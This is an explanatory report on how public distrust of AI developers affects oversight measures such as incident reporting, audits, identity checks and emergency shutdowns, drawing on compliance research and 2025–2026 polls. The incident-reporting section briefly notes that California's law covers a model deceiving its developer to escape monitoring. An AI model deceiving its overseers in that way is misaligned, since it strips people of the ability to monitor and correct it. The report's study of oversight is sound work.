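# Public distrust of AI developers and its effect on AI oversight

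## Four oversight measures and the cooperation each one needs

AI developers are the companies that build and offer advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Much of the oversight of these companies involves only the developer and a regulator. For example, a law requires a company to publish a safety plan, and an official reads it. Other measures depend on people outside both. Someone harmed by a chatbot has to report it, or nobody may find out. A hospital choosing an AI system has to trust the auditor who examined the developer. Users have to photograph their passports to prove who they are. If people distrust AI developers, which of these measures stop working?

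Incident reporting, audits, identity verification and emergency shutdown all need public cooperation. Each works only if people outside the company and the regulator do something to support it. For an audit, they must believe its findings and act on that belief, for example by buying or insuring the product.

### Trust, distrust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone whose conduct one cannot check, because one expects them to act well. Parents who leave a small child with a babysitter trust the babysitter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes such dependence as accepting that the other person could let you down while counting on them to be both able and willing to do the job. Parents who watch through a camera are relying on the camera, and the more they watch, the less they trust the babysitter. Trust is also usually limited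 to a task. Someone may trust Google to keep an email account running but not to judge whether its newest model is safe.

People want much of AI oversight, including audits and incident reports, because they would rather not rely on developers' own claims. Distrust is therefore a reason to have these measures, and it would be a problem if distrust also made them fail.

Distrust is the expectation that someone will act badly or carelessly. A woman who won't lend her brother the car because she expects him to dent it distrusts him. Her neighbour, who has never met him, neither trusts nor distrusts him. A pollster who counts everyone without trust as distrustful lumps the two together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who distrust someone tend to withdraw and keep their distance, even where they have to depend on that person. This is the main reason to expect trouble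 for a measure that relies on volunteers. But the philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy, whose account the encyclopedia describes, takes from Martin Luther King Jr.'s writings the idea that distrust can also move people to resist injustice. A user who expects the worst of a developer might therefore be quicker to report it.

Someone is trustworthy if they deserve trust, whether or not people trust them. An honest mechanic in a town full of crooked garages may have customers who suspect every bill. Polls measure how much people trust a developer, but they cannot show whether it is trustworthy, because a careless company could raise its poll numbers by advertising without becoming more careful.

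An authority has legitimacy when people believe it has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. A footballer treats the referee as legitimate if they think a red card was a mistake but walk off because the decision is the referee's to make. The psychologist Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes legitimacy as the property of an authority that leads people to feel they ought to defer to its decisions, and so to follow them voluntarily. Philosophers often use the word for power that is actually justified. This section uses the sense that refers only to beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces back to the sociologist Max Weber, because people's beliefs affect whether they cooperate.

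Feeling obliged to obey is different from obeying, and Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) model the two separately in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*. A taxpayer may accept the tax office's authority and still cheat a little, or despise the office and pay in full for fear of a fine. Compliance is voluntary when people follow a rule because they accept it, and enforced when they follow it because they would probably be caught and punished if they refused.

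### What each measure asks of people outside the company

Incident reporting is a system for users, staff or companies to report harm or near-harm caused by AI. The duty to report usually falls on companies. Under California SB 53 (2025), a state law on the most advanced models, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public may also report such incidents voluntarily, through a confidential portal run by the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

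*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may be unable to detect harms whose effects are spread thinly, and detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Those people have to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and report it. Reporting takes time and may compromise their privacy if the evidence is a personal conversation. Professionals can face greater risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law gives outside evaluators of AI models no protection from retaliation. People can easily decline to report, and nobody will know that they did. Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, take reports from anyone but offer no incentive to file them, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

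How much a scheme needs the public also depends on what it counts as an incident. California's definition includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if it results in death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, which an ordinary user would rarely be the first to know about. Sidhu and colleagues compare this definition with the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's includes violations of human rights and harm to communities, and the people affected are obvious witnesses to those.

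In an audit, someone examines a developer's systems or practices and reports a judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding version in which independent auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while others might get a summary or a redacted version. Buyers, insurers, investors and legislators would then have to believe a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it. No law can make them believe it, and nobody can see whether they privately doubt it. If the auditor was wrong or too friendly to the developer, a hospital that relied on the audit bears part of the damage.

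Identity verification means checking a user's identity or age before giving them access to an AI service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to have a physical government photo ID ready, and a phone in case they need to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. OpenAI uses Persona to check ages. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the company estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as conversation topics and hours of use. An adult wrongly moved to the teenage version can get the adult version back with a selfie or an ID document.

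Users risk a leak or misuse of a document they cannot easily change, or of an image of their face. The service can always see that a user has refused, but the consequences vary. Someone who declines OpenAI's age check after such a move can normally keep the account with the teenage restrictions. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* states that the company disables accounts that appear to belong to minors, and reinstates them if the user passes a check by another contractor, Yoti. OpenAI allows no exceptions for some other identity requests, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Users can still go to a competitor, or try to pass with somebody else's passport.

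Emergency shutdown is the sudden withdrawal of an AI model from use because of a suspected danger. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all its customers from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern. Customers can't refuse this kind of shutdown because the model runs on computers that the company controls.

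A shutdown needs cooperation after it happens. The model's users have to put up with interrupted work because of a danger that may turn out to be a false alarm, and they may never see the evidence for it. Those who object can publicly complain, sue or lobby for the model's return. They can also quietly move their work to another model, which may be no safer.

| Measure | Who outside the company must cooperate | What they must do or believe | What they risk | Can they refuse unseen? |
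|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Users, bystanders, outside evaluators | Notice a harm, connect it with AI, report it | Time, privacy, sometimes retaliation | Yes. Nobody can count unfiled reports |
| Audits | Buyers, insurers, investors, legislators, users | Believe a judgement without all the evidence, and act on it | Loss or injury if the auditor was wrong | Yes. Disbelief is private |
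| Identity verification | Users | Hand over an ID document or an image of their face | Leak or misuse of the document or image | No, though they can leave or cheat |
| Emergency shutdown | Customers and users | Accept the loss of a service at short notice | Interrupted work, perhaps for a false alarm | They cannot refuse the loss itself, but can quietly switch to another model |

The last column helps show where cooperation could be compelled. A regulator can punish only the refusals it can detect, so it could conceivably enforce identity checks, but it is hard to see how it could force a bystander to report a harm.

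### Three senses of "viable"

People who call a measure unviable may mean that no legislature or company will adopt it or keep it once complaints start, that people do not cooperate with it once it exists, or that it does not reduce harm. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) partly have the first meaning in mind when they warn, in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, that a public which supports oversight but distrusts the institutions meant to provide it may resist even a technically sound scheme.

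Any one of these can be present without the others. California's portal exists by law whether or not the public uses it. Every customer of an AI service might submit to an identity check, and one who is planning a cyberattack might pass it with a valid passport. Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons for audits: auditors find problems that the developer then fixes, and audits give outsiders confidence to invest in AI and use it. The developer can fix the problems even if no outsider believes the published summary, so an audit regime could make AI safer without winning over the public.

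### Whom people distrust

People may distrust the developer, the government, or an intermediary, which is a body between the public and the developer or regulator that receives reports, checks claims or holds data. Persona and independent auditors are intermediaries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a well-known example from aviation. NASA, the US space agency, collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots who would rather not admit a mistake to the regulator can tell NASA instead.

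Distrust of AI developers and distrust of the government can have opposite effects. The Commerce Department ordered the June shutdown, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg, and Anthropic obeyed while arguing publicly that the finding behind the order did not justify a recall. Customers who distrusted Anthropic had some reason to welcome the order, while those who distrusted the administration had reason to suspect a pretext. Someone who distrusts a developer may be more eager to report it, but may still stay silent if the report goes to a government office they distrust even more.

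*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) distinguishes public anxiety about AI from a loss of confidence in the institutions that build and govern it. A person can fear what AI will do to the job market and still think its developers are honest, so a poll that finds widespread worry about AI does not by itself show distrust of AI developers.

### The argument to test

The pessimistic case can be set out for any one of the measures like this:

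1. Trust in AI developers is low or falling.
2. The measure needs public cooperation.
3. Distrust of the developer reduces that cooperation.
4. Neither compulsion nor an intermediary can replace it.

Therefore the measure fails.

Opinion polls can provide evidence on premise 1. One good survey is enough to show that trust is low, but showing that it is falling requires asking comparable samples the same question in different years. The question also has to be about developers and let people say they have no opinion.

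Premise 2 depends mostly on how each measure works, so the evidence is in laws, company rules and the record of each measure in use. Measures also differ in how much cooperation they need. One credible report may be enough to expose a fault that has affected a thousand people. An identity check is useless if the few people it was meant to stop get round it, even if nearly everyone else cooperates.

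Premise 3 is a causal claim, and probably the hardest premise to establish. Theories of compliance give reasons to expect the effect, and survey experiments can test it under controlled conditions. In conjoint experiments, for example, people choose between options whose features vary at random, so researchers can measure how much each feature matters. But surveys record what people say they would do. Public health studies can show what people did when they distrusted the people advising them. The best of these studies use natural experiments, which are events that affected some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A correlation alone would be weak evidence, because people who distrust AI developers may use AI less and so have fewer incidents to report, which would look like a refusal to cooperate.

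Premise 4 contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first concerns compulsion. Levi and colleagues accept that a government can rule by force alone, but only with a great deal of surveillance and enforcement. The record of compulsory measures shows when governments can sustain that effort. The second claim concerns intermediaries and other ways around distrust. The most direct evidence on it comes from field experiments, in which researchers change how an institution approaches people in real life and count how many then cooperate.

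Even if we accept all four premises, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. A drop in cooperation makes a measure fail only if what remains is less than the measure needs, so the size of the drop matters as much as whether there is one. And a measure that fails for lack of cooperation may still reduce harm in another way, as an audit does when the developer fixes the problems the auditor found.

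## Theories of why people cooperate with institutions they distrust

Distrust of AI developers is a problem for oversight only if people cooperate less with institutions they distrust. Researchers who study policing, conscription and tax have debated whether they do for decades. A psychologist's theory of why people obey the police and a political scientist's theory of why they accept conscription both imply that people cooperate less when they have less trust. Psychologists who study tax argue that distrustful people may still comply if the authority is strong enough to make them. A group of economists argue that distrustful people want more regulation, even from a government they know to be corrupt. These theories are all about governments and citizens, so they apply to AI only as far as reporting a chatbot resembles calling the police or paying tax.

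### Fair procedures

*Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) argues that people obey authorities they consider legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy by whether the authority's procedures are fair. Police officers follow fair procedures, which criminologists call procedural justice, if they let people give their side, decide neutrally, treat people with respect and show that they mean well. Suppose an officer hears a speeding driver out and politely explains the ticket. The fine is the same as a rude officer would have imposed, but on this theory the driver is more likely to slow down next week, when no officer is watching.

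The book's evidence comes from telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984. Interviewers asked them what they thought of the city's police and courts, whether they had dealt with either in the past year, and how well they obeyed the law. A year later the interviewers called back a random 804 of them, so Tyler could test whether people whose opinion of the authorities had changed had also changed their behaviour. Those who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to comply with the law, and those who thought the procedures were fair were more likely to consider the authorities legitimate. People cared about having neutral, honest authorities who listened to them, as well as about winning.

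The theory implies that people are less likely to comply voluntarily where trust is low, but it also offers a remedy that doesn't require giving them what they want. Customers might accept the sudden loss of an AI model if they got a reason and a way to object. The vague order behind the June 2026 shutdown would do badly by this standard.

A survey like this can't establish that fair treatment causes obedience. Law-abiding people may simply think better of the police, and they may exaggerate how law-abiding they are. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), an update of their 2017 critique, the criminologists Nagin and Telep still saw a lack of evidence that making the police fairer changes how legitimate people think the police are and, in turn, how well people obey the law. They say their objection is more basic than the lack of randomised experiments, which some readers had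 taken to be their complaint. People form their view of the police over a lifetime, influenced by history, culture, community and family, so a few encounters with a courteous officer may change little. If the same goes for AI developers, a well-designed appeals form won't do much to change the view of someone who has spent years reading about data leaks.

Tyler answered the 2017 critique by citing experiments and other causal studies from outside policing, and argued that these were enough to justify going ahead with reforms. Both sides accept that there is little causal evidence from policing itself, and they mainly disagree about what to tell policymakers in the meantime.

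In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial on 120 high-crime residential streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They sent officers with five days of training in procedural justice to a random half of the streets, and officers without it to the rest. Observers who rode along without knowing which officers were trained found that the trained ones treated people more fairly. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and crime incidents on their streets fell by 14% relative to the other streets. Residents of the trained officers' streets were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force.

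But these residents did not come to see the police as more legitimate than residents of the comparison streets did. Crime fell without the change of belief that is supposed to link fair treatment to obedience. Residents' views may not have changed because untrained officers still did roughly half of the policing on their streets. Weisburd and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their findings do not support the process Tyler described, though they do support training the police to be fair.

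Incident reporting also needs people to volunteer information, which is different from obeying the law. Most studies of cooperation with the police ask people whether they would report a crime, and saying yes doesn't commit them to anything. *Reassessing the process-based model* (Kuen, 2024) looked at whether people had actually called the police. It interviewed 617 Baltimore residents, mostly on high-crime streets, in three rounds between 2013 and 2018. In the first round, they said how fairly and respectfully the police treated people. In the second, they said how far people ought to obey the police and the law even when they disagree. By the third, about 35% had called the police in the past year about a problem in their home or neighbourhood.

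Residents' trust in the police and their views of police fairness made practically no difference to whether they called the police, although the questions about trust and fairness were too closely related to separate their effects well. A sense of obligation did predict calls, and each extra point on a four-point scale went with 73% higher odds of calling. Each extra point of fear of crime went with more than double the odds.

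This is some evidence against the pessimistic case. People in Baltimore, a city with a long history of police violence, called the police when they were frightened or felt they should, largely regardless of how respectfully they thought the police treated people. I would treat this finding cautiously, because two of the three questions about obligation were about the law in general and the study can't rule out other causes. Baltimore's residents also had few alternatives to the police, whereas someone with a complaint about a chatbot can post it online and do nothing more.

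### Kept promises and shared burdens

Complying with conscription is a far greater sacrifice than complying with traffic law. Levi (1998) points out in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* that the benefits of a war could not outweigh dying in it, so self-interest alone can't explain why so many people have agreed to serve. Levi argues that consent is contingent, and that most citizens of democracies are more likely to give it if they believe the government and other citizens are treating them fairly. The government does this partly by keeping its promises, and other citizens do it by taking on their share of the burden.

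Canada's conscription vote during the Second World War is a good example. In 1939 the government promised not to conscript men to fight overseas, and in 1942 it asked voters to release it from that promise. Most voters outside Quebec agreed, but more than 70% of those in Quebec refused.

Levi and colleagues later combined this account with the one about fair procedures. In their model, people feel obliged to obey a government if it is trustworthy and its procedures are fair. In surveys from a range of African countries, they found that people who saw their government this way were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. These are again correlations between survey answers.

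A developer can meet one of these two conditions without meeting the other. If it answered every complaint courteously but dropped a safety commitment it had published, its users would have good reason not to believe its next commitment, even though they had little reason to complain about how it treated them. Levi (2022) argues in *Trustworthy Government* that a government has to demonstrate competence to win confidence and willing compliance, and that without public confidence it faces considerable noncompliance, as with some groups' reaction to COVID safety rules.

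The condition that other citizens also cooperate probably matters more for some AI oversight measures than for others. A user who submits a passport to verify their identity may feel foolish after learning that half the other users submitted someone else's. A company that loses access to an AI model in an emergency shutdown will resent the shutdown more if its competitors keep a similar model from another developer. Incident reporting depends less on other people's cooperation, since one report may be enough.

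### Trust and power in tax compliance

*Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) describes two ways a tax office can get people to pay. Taxpayers comply voluntarily when they trust the authorities, which here means holding a general opinion that the authorities are benevolent and work for the common good. The office can also enforce compliance if it has power, which means that taxpayers believe it can catch and punish evaders. A tax office with neither trust nor power collects very little.

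Trust in an office and its power to catch evaders each matter most when the other is low. An office that could catch every evader would collect the full amount even from people who despised it, and people who fully trust the office pay whether or not anyone checks. Each further increase in either trust or power also adds less compliance than the one before.

Kirchler and colleagues call their theory the "slippery slope" framework because they think compliance tends to slide unless a tax office has complete trust or complete power, which no real office has. If trust falls, taxpayers see a routine audit as a sign of suspicion and feel entitled to hide some income. The office responds with a more thorough audit, which they take as proof that it is treating them unfairly, and trust falls again. This process can also work in reverse, for example when honest taxpayers see cheats punished, but trust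 is harder to gain than to lose.

Power also depends partly on trust. In the paper's example, an office that people trust gets tips from whistleblowers about corporate tax evasion, which help it catch evaders. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty. It might respond to low trust by threatening developers with larger fines for hiding incidents, but it would need staff and users to report those incidents.

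Threats don't always increase compliance, even among the people who receive them. Kirchler and colleagues cite a field experiment in which tax authorities warned people that their next return would be closely examined. Compliance rose among people on low and middle incomes and fell among those on high incomes. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, write that regulating people through threats can weaken their own commitment to the rules. If so, an authority that switches to enforcement may lose some of the voluntary compliance it still had.

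*Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest cross-country test of the framework, an experiment with 14,509 students. Each student was randomly given one of four scenarios, in which trust in the tax authorities was high or low and their power was high or low, and then said how they would behave. Trust and power both increased the tax students intended to pay and reduced intended evasion. Voluntary compliance was highest when the authorities were trusted, and enforced compliance was highest when they were powerful. Despite some variation, both trust and power mattered across all 44 nations.

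The researchers had expected power to work better where trust was high. Instead, they found a negative interaction, meaning that the combined effect of power and trust was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This fits the original claim that each matters most when the other is low, and it suggests that enforcement may still work where people distrust the authorities. Earlier tests of the framework had found no interaction. But nearly nine in ten of the students were studying economics or business, their average age was 21, and no money was at stake. The experiment shows that people in very different countries reason about taxes in similar ways, but not that they pay them.

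Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher (2014) describe several European countries that have chosen to rely on trust by moving towards cooperative arrangements with taxpayers, under names such as "horizontal monitoring" and "fair-play initiatives".

### Distrust as a reason to regulate

People who expect companies to behave badly have a reason to want rules for them. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that countries with less trust have more government regulation. This held for trust in other people, corporations and political institutions, and for regulation of product markets, labour markets and judicial procedures.

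One model explains why people might want regulation even from officials they distrust. In the model, people first choose whether to become civic, which means learning not to harm others for their own gain. Some then go into business, where the uncivic ones do damage, for instance by selling contaminated milk. If voters expect many such producers, they support strict controls on who may do business. The officials who apply the controls come from the same population, and the uncivic ones take bribes. Voters know this but accept it because they prefer corrupt inspectors to unchecked contaminated milk.

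Regulation in turn affects trust. In a society with heavy regulation and widespread bribery, people gain less from being civic, so fewer make the effort and distrust persists. In a society where most people are civic, voters see little need for controls, officials have few chances to take bribes, and being civic remains worthwhile. The model therefore has more than one equilibrium, or self-sustaining state. Two countries with the same laws of economics and the same kinds of people can end up in different equilibria because they began with different expectations.

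Aghion and colleagues tested these implications by comparing trust with beliefs about what government should do, across both countries and individuals. They also looked at how trust and beliefs changed as socialist countries moved to market economies. In the model, distrust and regulation affect each other, and a correlation across countries can't separate the two effects. Bad companies could also cause both distrust and regulation without either affecting the other.

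Applied to AI, the model implies that distrust of developers increases demand for compulsory audits and incident reports, even among people with a low opinion of the government. This holds only if voters expect more harm from unregulated developers than from bad officials. Someone whose main fear is government surveillance could distrust OpenAI and still oppose a law that made the company collect passports. Voting for a regulation is also different from cooperating with it, and the model does not explain cooperation.

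### An invented example

Suppose a nurse notices that an AI system has recommended a dangerous dose. Using invented numbers, say that reporting it is worth 10 to her, because it may protect patients, and that the effort of reporting subtracts 2. If someone misuses the report, for example by giving her name to an employer who wanted the matter kept quiet, the harm to her subtracts another 40. If *p* is the chance of misuse, the expected value of reporting is 10 − 2 − 40*p*. The value of silence is 0, so she reports only if *p* is below 0.2.

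| Situation | Chance of misuse | Payoff from reporting | Payoff from silence | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary and no penalty | 0.3 | −4 | 0 | No |
| Intermediary that protects her report | 0.05 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Penalty of 6 for silence, always detected | 0.3 | −4 | −6 | Yes |
| Penalty of 6 for silence, detected half the time | 0.3 | −4 | −3 | No |

A penalty of 6 works only if the authority detects more than two-thirds of failures to report. If it detects one in ten, the penalty must exceed 40, which is worse for her than misuse of the report. With the intermediary, she is better off for noticing the dose, but even a penalty that works leaves her 4 worse off than if she had never noticed it, so the penalty gives her a reason to look less closely next time.

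Distrust of whoever receives the report raises *p*. Distrust of the developer can instead make her more likely to report, because she may think the company won't fix the fault unless forced to. If this makes reporting worth 15 to her, her payoff at a 0.3 chance of misuse is 1, and she reports even without a penalty or an intermediary.

### Well-placed trust

The nurse acts on her estimate of the chance of misuse, which may be wrong. If she estimates 0.05 when the true chance is 0.3, she reports and can expect to lose 4. In the reverse case, she stays silent and misses an expected gain of 6. A publicity campaign that lowered her estimate without protecting her report would bring in more reports but leave her worse off.

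The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people should trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust those who aren't, so more trust is the wrong aim. Institutions that want trust should first deserve it, then give people evidence they can use to judge whether those institutions are honest, competent and reliable. O'Neill doubts that publishing more information is enough, since people may be unable to assess it. One of her examples of useful evidence is a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. Customers can trust the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to them by agreeing to lose money if the socks are bad.

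An intermediary for AI incidents could similarly agree to compensate anyone whose identity it leaks. The nurse would not need to understand the intermediary's computer security, because the promise would give it a reason to be careful and limit her loss if it wasn't. She would still have to believe that it would pay, but a court could enforce the promise.

O'Neill's argument also points to a risk in fair procedures. If courteous treatment led people to trust a careless developer, they would cooperate more but be less safe. Asking whether a measure works despite distrust is useful only if we also ask whether the distrust is deserved.

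### Opposite predictions

Tyler and Levi's work suggests that if trust in AI developers fell sharply, oversight would weaken, with fewer people volunteering to report incidents and more dodging identity checks. Work by Aghion and colleagues suggests that demand for compulsory oversight would rise. According to Kirchler and colleagues' account, voluntary cooperation would shrink and overseers would have to replace it with detection and penalties.

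The same person might support a rule and refuse to comply with it. A father, for example, might vote for age checks on chatbots and then refuse to photograph his passport for one. Surveys of support for AI regulation are evidence of how he would vote, but studies of behaviour in epidemics are better evidence of whether he would comply.

In the theories of fair procedures and contingent consent, cooperation depends on trust in the authority that people are supposed to obey. Distrust of a developer would therefore directly weaken cooperation with an identity check that the developer runs, but not necessarily with a reporting line run by an independent body.

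Authorities can punish only the refusals they detect, so low trust should push oversight towards duties on companies and checks on users. Whether people file reports and believe audits would still depend on their willingness to cooperate.

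## What polls show about trust in AI developers

The pessimistic case begins with the premise that trust in AI developers is low or falling. Polls show that it is low in the United States, although many Americans have no opinion of most developers. Whether trust is falling depends on the question asked, the country and the starting year of the comparison.

### Businesses that use AI

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reports a web survey of 3,007 adults in May 2025. Three percent trusted businesses "a lot" and 28% trusted them "some", for a total of 31%, up from 21% in 2023. Forty-one percent did not trust businesses much, and 28% did not trust them at all.

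Trust fell to 27%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which is four points lower than in 2025 but six points higher than in 2023. Among adults under 30, trust has fallen much more sharply since 2025, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all has risen from 29% to 41%.

These questions are only indirectly about AI developers. A business that uses AI might be a bank with a customer service chatbot, and people can trust their bank without trusting the company that built the model.

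### AI companies and their leaders

The polling company Morning Consult asks about AI brands by name. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, explains that respondents say whether they trust each brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or that they don't know or have no opinion. American adults gave these answers in March and April 2026:

| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Don't know or no opinion | Trust not much or not at all |
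|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 44% | 23% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 73% | 9% |
| Average of leading brands | 25% | 58% | 17% |

On average, only a quarter of Americans trusted a given leading AI brand, but fewer distrusted it. Trust in AI developers is therefore low in the sense that few people trust them, but not in the sense that most people expect them to behave badly.

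Morning Consult also tracks net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average for ten leading brands rose from about 6 points at the start of 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the decline began during a run of bad headlines about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on mental health and privacy. Seven of the ten brands lost net trust over the year to April 2026. Elon Musk's xAI lost the most, at 5.5 points, while Gemini gained 6 points.

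This series fits the premise best of all the American ones because it repeats the same question, mostly about developers or their main products, and allows respondents to have no opinion. But someone who finds Gemini useful might say they trust it without having thought about how Google tests its models.

People judge AI companies more harshly as a group. Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026 whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, and net trust in AI companies was −14. In the same survey, 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

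The worst figures come from an August 2026 poll in which CNBC and Generation Lab asked young Americans whether they trusted named executives to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman and 81% did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that around 75% distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

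All 1,088 respondents were aged 18 to 34, which Lahiri does not mention, so the results do not represent Americans in general. The poll also seems to have had no option for people without an opinion, since 35% said they trusted Nadella and the other 65% said they did not. If nearly three-quarters of adults have no opinion of Anthropic, many of those who said they did not trust its chief executive had probably never heard of him.

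Other polls ask about leaders as a group. In *Key finding*, Ludwig (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that few Americans trust the heads of tech companies to do what is best for the public. This group includes leaders of companies that don't develop AI. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asks specifically about leaders of major AI companies. But the phrase "in general" does not distinguish trusting a leader to keep conversations private from trusting them to withdraw a dangerous model.

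*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain have an unfavourable view of AI companies. Tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* Morning Consult's US ranking of 198 industries by distrust also puts tobacco first, with AI tenth. An industry's unpopularity need not make identity checks impossible, since people still show identification to buy cigarettes, although they show it to a shopkeeper rather than to the tobacco company.

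### Trust in AI's answers

Many polls described as measuring trust in AI ask whether the information it provides is reliable. They get very different results:

| Poll of US adults | Sample | What counts as trust | Share who trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | 1,090 | "A lot" or "some" trust in information from AI | 50% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 | Trusting AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide accurate information | 47% |
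| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 | Thinking they can trust AI's information "most" or "almost all" of the time | 21% |

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) counts the 45% of people who have "some trust" as trusting AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts the 49% who would trust it "only some of the time" as not trusting it. Someone who finds chatbots useful but checks their answers could truthfully give either response. Counting Quinnipiac's middle group as trusting AI would raise the share who trust it from 21% to 70%.

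Trust also depends on the task. In the YouGov (2026) poll, 47% of respondents trusted AI to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask.

None of these questions is about developers. A lawyer might think that ChatGPT often invents court cases but that OpenAI is honest about the problem. Another might rely on ChatGPT every day but expect OpenAI to hide a serious accident.

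Americans are using AI more. Quinnipiac University found that the share who had used it to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while trust in its information barely changed. Morning Consult found that chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share of people who do not trust AI at all also rose, from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

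People who use AI more also trust it more. In NORC's poll, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in the information AI provides, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. Either way, trust has not grown as much as use.

In polls, worry about AI has risen more than trust has fallen. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in under a year. Lahiri reports that 52% of respondents in Pew's surveys are now more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. These figures may explain why trust seems to have collapsed, but people can worry about AI without distrusting its developers.

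### Republicans and Democrats

Trust in AI companies has become more partisan in the United States. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of highly visible brands, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios reports that the gap was 12 points by 2026. But Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only one point, and it ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration that year by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These scores are only rough evidence of trust, because a company's reputation also depends on other factors.

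Morning Consult's figures show a similar divide. Among Democrats, average net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Gallup, however, found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group. Both findings can be correct, since Morning Consult's is about AI brands and Gallup's is about all businesses, and they cover different months.

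If trust in AI developers depends on party loyalty, it could change after an election even if developers behave the same way. A reporting scheme or an audit summary might also convince one party's supporters more than the other's.

### Other countries

Outside the English-speaking world, trust is often higher and has mostly been rising. Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT, the AI brand it tracks most widely, in 28 countries. Net trust averaged 62 in three African countries, 51 in three South American countries, 50 in eight Asian countries and 20 in Europe. It was lowest in Canada, at 3, and Australia, at 7.

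Over the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia but rose in nearly every other country Morning Consult tracks. It rose by 10 points in India and by almost 5 in Britain. Trust in Gemini rose in the United States. In Japan, trust in both brands rose along with their use.

Differences between countries may partly reflect who takes the surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Nigerian respondents to another online survey were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Such people may know AI better and like it more. Also, ChatGPT is a product, so opinions of it are only a rough guide to what people think of OpenAI.

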